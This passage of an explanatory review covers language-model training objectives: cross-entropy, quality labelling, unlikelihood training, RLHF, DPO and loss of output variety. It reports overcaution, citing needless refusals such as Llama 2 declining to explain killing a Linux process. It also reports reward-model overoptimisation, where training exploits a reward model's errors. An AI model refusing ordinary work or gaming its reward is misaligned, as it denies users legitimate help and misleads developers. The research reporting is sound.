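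new probability ∝ exp[(1 + a) × log Q(token) − a × future entropy].

The number a is fitted separately for each position. When a is positive, the formula penalises a token that would disrupt the text, but can leave an equally rare one unpenalised if the text continues smoothly after it. Temperature and top-p treat both tokens the same way.

The proof shows that a better trade-off is possible, but it assumes that a model can learn to predict future entropy accurately. The procedure would also need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, which makes it impractical as it stands.

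Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion with a method that people can run, at least approximately. They choose measures such as repetition and coherence, and look for the distribution closest to the model's that matches human text on all of them. The solution, R, multiplies the probability of each whole text by a weight. They prove that

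H(P, R) = H(P, Q) − KL(R‖Q),

so any correction of this kind lowers the cross-entropy on human text. In practice, the program samples several continuations and picks one at random according to the weights. In their experiments, this did better than standard decoding methods in human evaluation.

### Which faults belong to the loss

If correcting a fault would lower the loss, the loss already penalised that fault and training failed to remove it. Ji and colleagues' equation implies that excess repetition and incoherence in sampled text are faults of this kind. The drift that Cao and colleagues measured is another, as is the probability that Shi and colleagues' systems gave to blanks. Cross-entropy is still partly responsible, because it penalises small amounts of junk so lightly that it gives training only a weak signal to remove the last of it.

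Blank and looping modes are mostly a decoding problem. Yoshida and colleagues show by example that even a perfect predictor could have such modes, though sampling from it would almost never produce them. Decoding also causes the loss of variety at low temperatures, which people accept because low temperatures hide errors in the learned probabilities.

These experiments mostly used ordinary human text as the standard, so none of them tests the most serious objection to cross-entropy, which is that it does not reward excellent text more than ordinary text.

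## Experiments that weight or label training text by quality

Cross-entropy counts every text equally, so an obvious remedy is to count better texts more, which requires scoring them first. Some researchers have instead changed the loss in ways that don't require judging quality, and their results show which problems can't be solved without such judgements.

### The reweighted distribution

Give each text x a weight w(x) that grows with its quality, and multiply its loss by that weight. The average loss becomes

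L = −Σ P(x) w(x) log Q(x).

Let Z be the average weight, Σ P(x) w(x), and define a new distribution

R(x) = P(x) w(x) / Z.

Since P(x) w(x) = Z R(x),

L = −Z Σ R(x) log Q(x) = Z × [H(R) + KL(R‖Q)].

Neither Z nor H(R) depends on the model, so by Gibbs' inequality the loss is lowest when the model's distribution Q equals the reweighted distribution R. In R, each text's probability is its original probability times its weight, rescaled so that the total is 1.

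In the earlier example, excellent authors wrote 10% of the texts. If their texts get a weight of 9 and all others a weight of 1, the two groups have equal total weight (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1), so a model that perfectly predicts the reweighted distribution writes excellent text half the time. With a weight of 81, it does so 90% of the time. Filtering out the ordinary text gives it a weight of zero, so the model writes only excellent text.

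Filtering and weighting both reduce the effective amount of training data. Filtering might keep only 100 of 1,000 texts. Giving those 100 a weight of 9 and the rest a weight of 1 keeps all 1,000, but the heavily weighted texts dominate the average. By a standard formula from survey statistics, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted set is only as informative as 360 texts of equal weight. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of text that nobody has written, because there are no examples to weight.

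Labelling avoids some of this cost. Before training, someone puts the word "good" in front of each excellent text and "ordinary" in front of the rest. The loss remains plain cross-entropy, and the user later asks for good text by starting the prompt with that word. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor then writes text x with probability

P(x | good) = P(x) × P(good | x) / P(good).

Conditioning on the label "good" also reweights the distribution, with each text weighted by its chance of getting that label. If the labels are accurate, the result is the same distribution that filtering aims for. But the network has trained on all the text, so it can learn grammar and facts from ordinary authors without copying their habits when the prompt contains "good". Labelling also gives the prompt a reliable meaning, whereas telling a model trained on unlabelled text that a masterpiece follows has little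 effect.

Labelling errors quickly reduce these gains. Suppose excellent authors wrote 10% of the texts, and the labeller is right about 90% of the texts in each group. Half of the texts labelled "good" then come from ordinary authors, because each group contributes 9% of the full dataset. A model asked for good text will therefore imitate the excellent authors only half the time. Filtering with the same labels gives the same 50% and discards 82% of the data.

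### Five objectives compared

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training with five objectives that use a score for each sentence or line of the training data. Automatic programs assigned the scores. For each objective, they trained small models from scratch, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training data. The separate tasks were to produce text without insults, text without personal details such as email addresses, and Python code that follows the language's official style guide.

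| Objective | What it does with low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Marks each sentence or line as good or bad | Best balance of clean output and general ability |
| Filtering | Discards documents with a low average score | Very clean output, but the largest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Worked well against insults, poorly on the other tasks |
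| Reward weighting | Multiplies its loss by exp(score/β) | Slightly cleaner output, with a clear loss of ability |
| Advantage weighting | The same, after subtracting the score the model expected | Much like reward weighting |

The average toxicity score of the models' own text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training on labelled text. To check general ability, the researchers measured how far each model's probabilities diverged from those of GPT-3, which was over a thousand times larger, and gave the models other tests. Models trained on labelled text were slightly better than ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage. But in programming, ordinary training beat labelling, and filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

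Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of labelling to learning from all of the text without imitating all of it, which fits the theory. The poor results of reward weighting are harder to explain, because weights and labels can aim at the same distribution. Mild weights may partly explain them, because making insults ten times rarer requires giving them a tenth of the normal weight. The derivation also describes perfect predictors, while the experiments used very small networks.

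The timing of the labels also mattered. Some models trained in the ordinary way for 50% or 90% of the tokens and then switched to labelled text. On the privacy task, these models produced 0.0018 and 0.0023 personal details per character, respectively, compared with 0.0013 for models trained with labels from the start. When another language model wrote prompts designed to extract such details, it needed ten rounds of improvement to extract as many from a model trained with labels from the start as it extracted from a model that switched later in one round.

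These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from bad text without reproducing it, but weaker evidence that it can produce excellent text, because all three scores measure faults, and a text can be free of insults and still be dull. The program that scored the training data also graded the output, so any systematic error in its scoring would have gone unnoticed. Labelling also made the output a little less varied.

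### Labels in larger training runs

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled each document by putting the name of its source website in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. The ordinary model had lower perplexity, 12.9 against 13.3, so its lower loss did not correspond to better test scores.

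The label could also be used in a prompt to request better answers. With the name of a trivia site before the question, the model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. With the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it got 53.6%, and with no label 54.7%. Even invented site names helped. But without a label, a model trained only on labelled text scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. The final unlabelled stage of training is meant to prevent this drop.

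A website's name reveals a good deal about its subject and style as well as its quality, and training with scrambled names also worked. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

Explicit quality labels have a more mixed record. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that they didn't speed up training at all.

*Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), traces the failure to coarse labels. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned no faster with three grades of quality than without labels. When the scores were about ten times finer, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

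Fan and colleagues left the label blank when they tested the models, so their result is about learning speed and doesn't show that asking for the top grade produces better text. Their data also lacked the lowest-scoring pages. Labels can do harm too. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at identifying what kind of text they were continuing when the prompt was short.

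### Penalties for repetition

Training can target some easily recognised faults without a general quality score. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) started with repetition. They trained a network on Wikipedia articles and had it continue other articles by greedy decoding. On average, 43% of the phrases in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

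Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss at each position:

−log Q(next token) − α Σ log (1 − Q(c)),

where the sum runs over every token c that has already appeared in the text, except the one that really comes next. If the model gives a used word a probability of 0.5, the penalty with α = 1 is 1 bit. At 0.9 it is 3.3 bits. A second version has the model write its own continuations and penalises the tokens in any phrase that it repeats. The table shows the results on a separate test set, again with greedy decoding.

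| Training | Repeated four-word phrases | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on used words | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Penalty on the model's own repeats | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the penalized model only 59% of the time, which could have been chance, although a small group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

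Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective itself for the repetition, but the table only partly supports them. Penalising the model's own repeats removed most of the loops and slightly lowered the perplexity, so cross-entropy was compatible with removing the loops but gave too weak a training signal to do so.

The penalty on used words, however, does conflict with accurate prediction. Suppose a word has already appeared and really does come next with probability p. If it is the only word under penalty, the loss is lowest at

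q = p / [p + (1 + α)(1 − p)].

For p = 0.5 and α = 1, this gives one third. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would repeat words less often than people do.

### Training on what the model already finds likely

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, treat writing as reinforcement learning that uses only human examples, not samples from the model. Their method, GOLD, multiplies the ordinary training step for each token by the model's probability for that token and by an estimated reward. A copy of the model that has had ordinary training supplies the reward, which is higher when the next few tokens are also likely. Rare and difficult tokens therefore have little effect on training.

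The three words about the cat have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If their rewards are equal, the weighted-loss result implies that weighting each word by its own probability gives 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which rescale to 67%, 17% and 17%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would give the same probabilities. If the weights are then updated and training continues, "mat" rises to 80%, and eventually the model writes nothing else. GOLD limits this effect by setting a minimum weight.

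This trade-off can be worthwhile for tasks such as summarising an article. Pang and He had a pretrained model write questions about a passage. Training with GOLD raised the model's perplexity from 6.0 to 7.7, but judges preferred the GOLD-trained model's questions in 38% of comparisons and the ordinarily trained model's in 28.5%, with the rest tied. In an older network, question quality declined for questions longer than about 14 words after ordinary training but held steady after training with GOLD.

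Pang and He make an exception for creative writing, where people want many different good answers. Weighting by confidence is also a poor substitute for weighting by quality when the best choice is uncommon. If a word that ordinary authors favor has probability 0.9 and a word that excellent authors favor has probability 0.1, squaring the probabilities cuts the excellent choice to about 1%.

The MixCE objective, which mixes the forward and reverse divergences, ends up with a similar formula. Nobody can compute the reverse part for real text, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it by weighting each token's training step by

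η + (1 − η) × Q(token),

where η sets the mixture. At η = 1 this is ordinary training, and at η = 0 the text degenerated. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large and asked people to compare plain samples. On Wikipedia text, 135 judgements favoured MixCE and 85 favoured ordinary training, and general web text gave a similar result. On stories the count was 111 to 119, so there was no sign of an improvement. Tuning top-p sampling for the ordinary model also removed most of MixCE's advantage on automatic measures, which suggests that the new loss mainly trims the same junk that decoding can trim afterwards.

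### Comparing whole texts

The methods so far mostly adjust one token at a time. Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compare complete continuations instead. For each prompt they take the real continuation y₁ and several synthetic ones, some written by the model and others made by damaging real text or borrowing it from another prompt. Each gets a score

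s(y) = β log [Q(y) / Q₀(y)],

where Q₀ is the model before this stage of training. The loss is minus the log of the real continuation's share, exp s(y₁) / Σ exp s(y). It falls when the model raises the probability of the real text by more than that of the imitations.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way to follow instructions beat the human-written answers 64.3% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5, compared with 50.5% after ordinary training. For a smaller model, the rate rose from 47.1% to 50.6%. On Wikipedia text, the new training alone did worse than ordinary training (45.5% against 50.8%), and only a blend of the two models' parameters did better (53.8%).

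The best version also ranked the synthetic texts by their similarity to the real one. In the simplest version, with synthetic texts sampled from the starting model and β = 1, the ideal solution is the data distribution, as it is for cross-entropy. Comparing whole texts may therefore be a better way to match the data, but it doesn't train the model to write better than the data.

Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, shows how far ordinary fine-tuning can fall short of that target. Rosmine trained Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 185,000 cleaned web texts and compared their output with similar human texts. The share of outputs with two easily counted oddities depended heavily on the sampling temperature.

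| Source | Three sentences in a row with the same first word | Non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned model, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| Distribution fine-tuning | 18.6% | 8.1% |

A low temperature produced monotonous prose, a high one let in stray characters, and no temperature fixed both problems. Here again, a small error in the model's probabilities could spoil many texts. If the texts averaged 1,000 tokens, one stray token in about 2,200 would spoil 36% of them but raise the loss by less than a thousandth of a bit per token.

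Rosmine's alternative, distribution fine-tuning, trains the model so that its outputs as a group resemble the training texts as a group. A judge model chose the fine-tuned model's output over the human text in 40% of comparisons, where 50% would be a perfect match. Ordinary fine-tuning reached about 25% at its best setting. Distribution fine-tuning is proprietary, so other researchers can't yet check why it works. Rosmine suggests that ordinary fine-tuning misses information about the distribution because it trains on one example at a time. But cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the whole distribution, so the failure was that training didn't reach that minimum. Earlier post-training may also have contributed, since the experiments started from chat models rather than base models.

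The same judge preferred GPT-5.4's text to the human text 98% of the time, even though GPT-5.4's text was much less like the human text by Rosmine's other measures. As Rosmine warns, judge models tend to favour machine-written prose. Still, writing like a person and scoring well with a judge model are different goals, and a developer has to choose between them.

### Where the quality score comes from

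In large training runs, the quality score usually comes from a classifier. Developers collect a small set of trusted documents, train the classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that look most like the trusted set. *MiniCPM4* (2025) notes that the trusted examples are mainly selected by people or chosen using another language model's ratings.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a filter doesn't work quite as developers suppose, because an ideal classifier ranks a page by its probability in the trusted set divided by its probability on the web. Suppose recipes make up 20% of the trusted set and 10% of the web, while physics lectures make up 2% and 0.1%. The ratio is 2 for recipes and 20 for lectures, so a strict filter keeps the lectures and drops the recipes, even though recipes are ten times as common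 in the trusted set.

They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered more and more strictly. Scores on school science questions generally rose. But with some trusted sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The loss kept falling on the tenth of trusted documents that looked least like the web, but rose sharply on the tenth that looked most like it. Filtered web text could be better training material than the trusted set, apparently because the filter also avoided text like that set's weaker documents.

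Nait Saada and colleagues then tried a stricter test of quality. They argue that if one text is cleaner than another, it should be so much easier to learn from that a model trained on it predicts even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text does. Artificial mixtures of clean and damaged documents passed this test, but the classifier's rankings didn't. They conclude that the classifier's scores are closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

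Other work suggests the same. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style raises its score from a classifier meant to detect educational value. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that quality classifiers can remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

Such errors can leave the filtered data only slightly better than the original. Suppose 10% of the texts are excellent, and a filter keeps 40% of those and 30% of the ordinary ones because it responds mostly to an encyclopaedic tone. Excellent texts then make up 0.04/0.31, or 13%, of what remains. The developer has discarded 69% of the data, including most of the best writing, to raise the share of excellent texts by three percentage points. Lower loss on the filtered text can't reveal the mistake, because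 it measures how well the model predicts that text, not whether the filter selected good writing.

Even an accurate quality score may measure the wrong thing. The labels that Fan and colleagues used derive from Llama 3's ratings of 410,000 web pages for educational value, on a scale of 0 to 5. That scale suits a model that will be tested on science questions, but a great short story would probably score below a competent worksheet.

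## Experiments that train on human preferences

If a quality classifier ranks a worksheet above a great short story, an alternative is to ask people which text is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses their answers to score text, then trains a model to write text that scores well. Developers used it to build ChatGPT and Claude.

### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts.

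1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written summaries with ordinary cross-entropy. The result is the starting model.
2. Show people two summaries of the same post and have them choose the better one.
3. Train a reward model to predict their choices. It is a copy of the starting model with a new output layer that gives each summary a single number.
4. Have the language model write summaries, score each complete summary with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ones more likely.

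If the preferred summary scores r₁ and the other scores r₂, the reward model's loss is

−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary. With natural logarithms, the loss is then 0.31 if the person does prefer it and 1.31 if not. This is also a cross-entropy loss, but the model now predicts a judgement about two texts.

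In the last step, training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If Q₀ is the starting model's distribution and Q the current one, the full reward for a text y is

r(y) − β log [Q(y)/Q₀(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over everything the model writes, the penalty is β × KL(Q‖Q₀), a reverse divergence. Stiennon and colleagues want it to stop the model from collapsing to one kind of output, and to keep its writing close to the texts on which the reward model learned. It is much better at keeping the writing familiar than at keeping it varied. A model that dropped half of what the starting model writes, and kept the rest in proportion, would pay only β × 0.69. With β at 0.1, a gain of 0.07 in reward would cover that.

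### The optimum

The average reward, penalty included, is

J(Q) = Σ Q(y) {r(y) − β log [Q(y)/Q₀(y)]}.

To find the best Q, define a new distribution

R(y) = Q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log [R(y)/Q₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the average reward leaves

J(Q) = β log Z − β KL(Q‖R).

Z doesn't depend on Q, so by Gibbs' inequality the average reward is highest when Q equals R. The optimum is therefore another reweighted distribution, with weights exp(reward/penalty).

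Suppose the starting model writes excellent text 10% of the time, and excellent text scores 1 point more than ordinary text. The odds of excellent text start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by e^(1/β).

| Penalty β | Weight on excellent text | Share of excellent text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

Weighting the training data could produce the same shares, but someone would have to find or write the excellent examples. With preference training, people only have to recognise better text when the model produces it, which is often easier.

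The optimum gives zero probability to any text that the starting model would never write. In theory, though, it can make a one-in-a-billion answer common, because at a β of 0.05, a reward gap of 1 point multiplies the odds by about 485 million. In practice, training can only reward answers that the model has produced, so the starting model's coverage still matters.

### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

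Stiennon and colleagues chose this method because they distrusted likelihood as a guide to quality. They argue that maximum likelihood does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate bad human examples as well as good ones. They also mention that a model can drift when it continues its own output.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The larger feedback-trained model did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, raters still preferred its summaries to the human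 ones about 65% of the time.

The most direct evidence about cross-entropy comes from a side experiment that tested whether the supervised model's log-probabilities could predict people's choices. The log-probabilities were no longer useful for this once the summaries were all fairly good. In pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained models, people preferred the more probable one no more than 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Using a larger supervised model didn't reliably help. The reward models picked the preferred summary 62% of the time.

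The reward models also detected the kind of error that cross-entropy barely penalizes. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

The human summaries came from the Reddit users who wrote the posts, so the result doesn't show that the models outdid expert writers. Raters gave only 23% of the human summaries full marks for overall quality, compared with 45% for the larger feedback-trained model. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of paid work, and the researchers couldn't afford to spend the same effort on high-quality demonstrations for the supervised model. The experiment therefore didn't test whether some of the improvement might have come from better data with the old loss.

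### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs, and used both to train GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

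This result mostly reflects a difference in what the models were trained to do. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, where a likely continuation of a question may be another question. Ouyang and colleagues therefore call the language-modelling objective "misaligned". Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of what to do. Prompting therefore closed part of the gap without changing the model.

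Comparing InstructGPT with a supervised version, trained on the contractors' answers with cross-entropy, is a fairer test of the loss. InstructGPT won about 73% of those comparisons. On tasks where the answer should have used only information from the prompt, it also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

Preference training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in further training on pretraining text, with the usual likelihood objective, largely fixed this. In effect, training needed the likelihood objective to preserve what the model knew and the preference objective to specify how it should answer.

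InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Contractors who had produced no training data liked its outputs about as much as those who had, which suggests that it hadn't just learned individual quirks. But contractors hired to judge responses to everyday requests may not be good judges of poetry.

### Too much optimisation

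A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, and reinforcement learning can exploit its mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they weakened the penalty. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually raters tended to dislike the summaries the reward model scored highest.

Carefully measuring how optimising against a reward model affects quality would be very expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large reward model's scores for the language models' output rose and then fell.

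Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For Best-of-N, the gain in true score fitted the curve

d × (a − b × d),

and for reinforcement learning it fitted

d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The Best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

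Random error in the scores can't easily explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then pushing the score higher keeps improving the text, though on average quality rises only half as much as the score. For the text to get worse, the reward model must make more systematic errors on the unusual texts that heavy optimisation finds.

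Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the best trade-off, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they rearrange the formula for the optimum to give the reward of a text as β log (R/Q₀) plus a constant, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. They can therefore replace r in the reward model's loss with β log (Q/Q₀) and train the language model directly on the comparisons. (Feng and colleagues used the same score to compare real and synthetic continuations.) Over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization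 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

A model can raise its reward by writing something that nobody wants, but it can lower its cross-entropy on fresh human text only by predicting that text better. The reward is closer than cross-entropy to what people care about, but developers can't safely optimize it as far.

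### Objective mismatch

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes over-optimisation as part of a broader problem it calls objective mismatch. Developers train a reward model to predict comparisons, train the language model to score well on the reward model, and then evaluate the language model with other tests or with users. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, though developers tend to assume that it carries over.

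Reward models typically agree with people on only 60–75% of new comparisons. If a reward model gives slightly too much credit to cautious phrases, training will make the chatbot use them more. Lambert and Calandra connect this with the wordiness, hedging and needless refusals of early chatbots. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

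The low agreement is partly due to disagreement among the raters. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests on news summaries, the larger reward model matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, while raters matched each other's 66.9% of the time. No reward model can do much better than that when people disagree so often, and a single score doesn't show the disagreement.

Lambert and Calandra accept that next-token prediction is also mismatched with evaluation, since almost every evaluation judges a whole answer rather than separate tokens. They worry that in preference training, developers treat a rising reward as direct evidence of a better model, though few would treat a falling loss that way. They offer an argument rather than an experiment, so they don't establish how much of any particular fault comes from the mismatch.

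### Better answers, less variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison of three methods, all starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, and Best-of-N, which used a reward model to select from 16 of the supervised model's answers. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers.

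Both methods that used a reward model beat supervised fine-tuning. They also did so when models trained on Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, though quality fell by a similar amount for every method. RLHF generalised much better than supervised fine-tuning to instructions with several connected steps, which differed most from the training data.

To measure variety, the researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests a house style. Best-of-16 didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, even though it used the same kind of reward model, so the reward model alone can't explain this similarity across posts.

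The models did not differ meaningfully, however, on a measure based on whether the summaries' statements contradicted or implied one another. The researchers also found no meaningful difference in early tests on instruction following, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

Some loss of variety is also intended. A model that writes excellent text 99.9% of the time must stop writing most of the ordinary texts it used to write. That doesn't explain why it would also stop writing some of the excellent ones. In the formula for the optimum, two texts with the same reward keep their original proportions, so perfect training with perfect scores would preserve the variety among equally excellent texts.

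Real training doesn't follow the formula closely. Under the formula, a large enough penalty should restore the starting model's variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the summaries of each post became less varied. Quality also fell, as expected.

### When a majority takes everything

Even perfect training can narrow a model sharply when people's tastes differ. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one ending to a story and 40% prefer another, and the starting model writes both equally often. A reward model that fits these comparisons gives the popular ending a lead of log (0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the optimum, the odds in its favour are

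(0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the model would write the popular ending 60% of the time, matching the raters, but with β = 0.1 that would rise to 98%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general result of this kind and points out that it applies even to trivial choices. If people have almost no preference between two synonyms, the trained model may still use one of them nearly all the time.

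*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to a more basic cause, the goal of maximising average reward. If two answers are equally good, always giving one of them earns the same average reward as alternating between them. An answer that happens to come up more often also gets reinforced more often, so a small early lead can grow. The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's probability, which removes the advantage of being common.

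Other researchers have changed the preference comparisons. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that treat two similarly good answers as a tie, and DivPO, which favours varied answers when choosing which to reward.

### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters are part of the problem. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward model will learn to favour conventional text even when it is no better. The paper calls this typicality bias and writes the reward as

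r(y) = true quality + α log Q₀(y),

where a positive α means that raters favour text that the base model already finds likely.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. Two base models gave estimates for α of 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in probability raised the odds that the more probable answer was preferred by 42–47%.

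In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker support because the comparisons did not control for correctness, and in one collection GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people. Even in HelpSteer, a clearer answer could be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one, so raters who preferred it would be rewarding quality.

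Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives

R(y) ∝ Q₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

The exponent has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the three words about the cat are equally good, then with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the probability of "mat" rises from 50% to 98%.

For longer texts, the estimate implies a much smaller effect than this formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured α using the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 100-token answer, the extra term in the exponent should be a hundred times smaller, so the exponent would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The experiment is good evidence that raters prefer familiar text, but it doesn't show that this preference is strong enough to cause most of the sameness.

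Other evidence suggests that much of the loss happens before raters have any influence. Zhang and colleagues tracked the variety of poems from Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model, through its training. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so the supervised stage accounted for the larger drop. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two related models and found that the data mattered more than the stage. The "Think" model lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning on answers from only two other models. For the "Instruct" model, further supervised training on more varied sources recovered a median of 40% of that loss. Instruct's sharpest drop came later, during DPO.

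Both of those supervised stages used cross-entropy. Variety fell in one and recovered in the other, as expected from an objective that trains a model to match its data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that some models were more varied than the target text and others less, and that supervised fine-tuning could move both kinds towards the target.

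### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. They reason that a request for one answer gets the most typical one, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a set of different answers.

When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised an automatic measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

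| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list gave nearly all of the benefit, while for poems and stories, also asking for probabilities seemed to help. With this method, Tulu's variety score stayed at around 30% after DPO, nearly three times the score for direct requests. Evidently, many of the alternatives remained in the model after preference training, and a different prompt could elicit them.

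Variety is only useful if the answers are good, and the evidence for their quality is weaker. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality of the answers to the creative tasks, and the basic version of the prompt lowered those scores somewhat, especially for smaller models.

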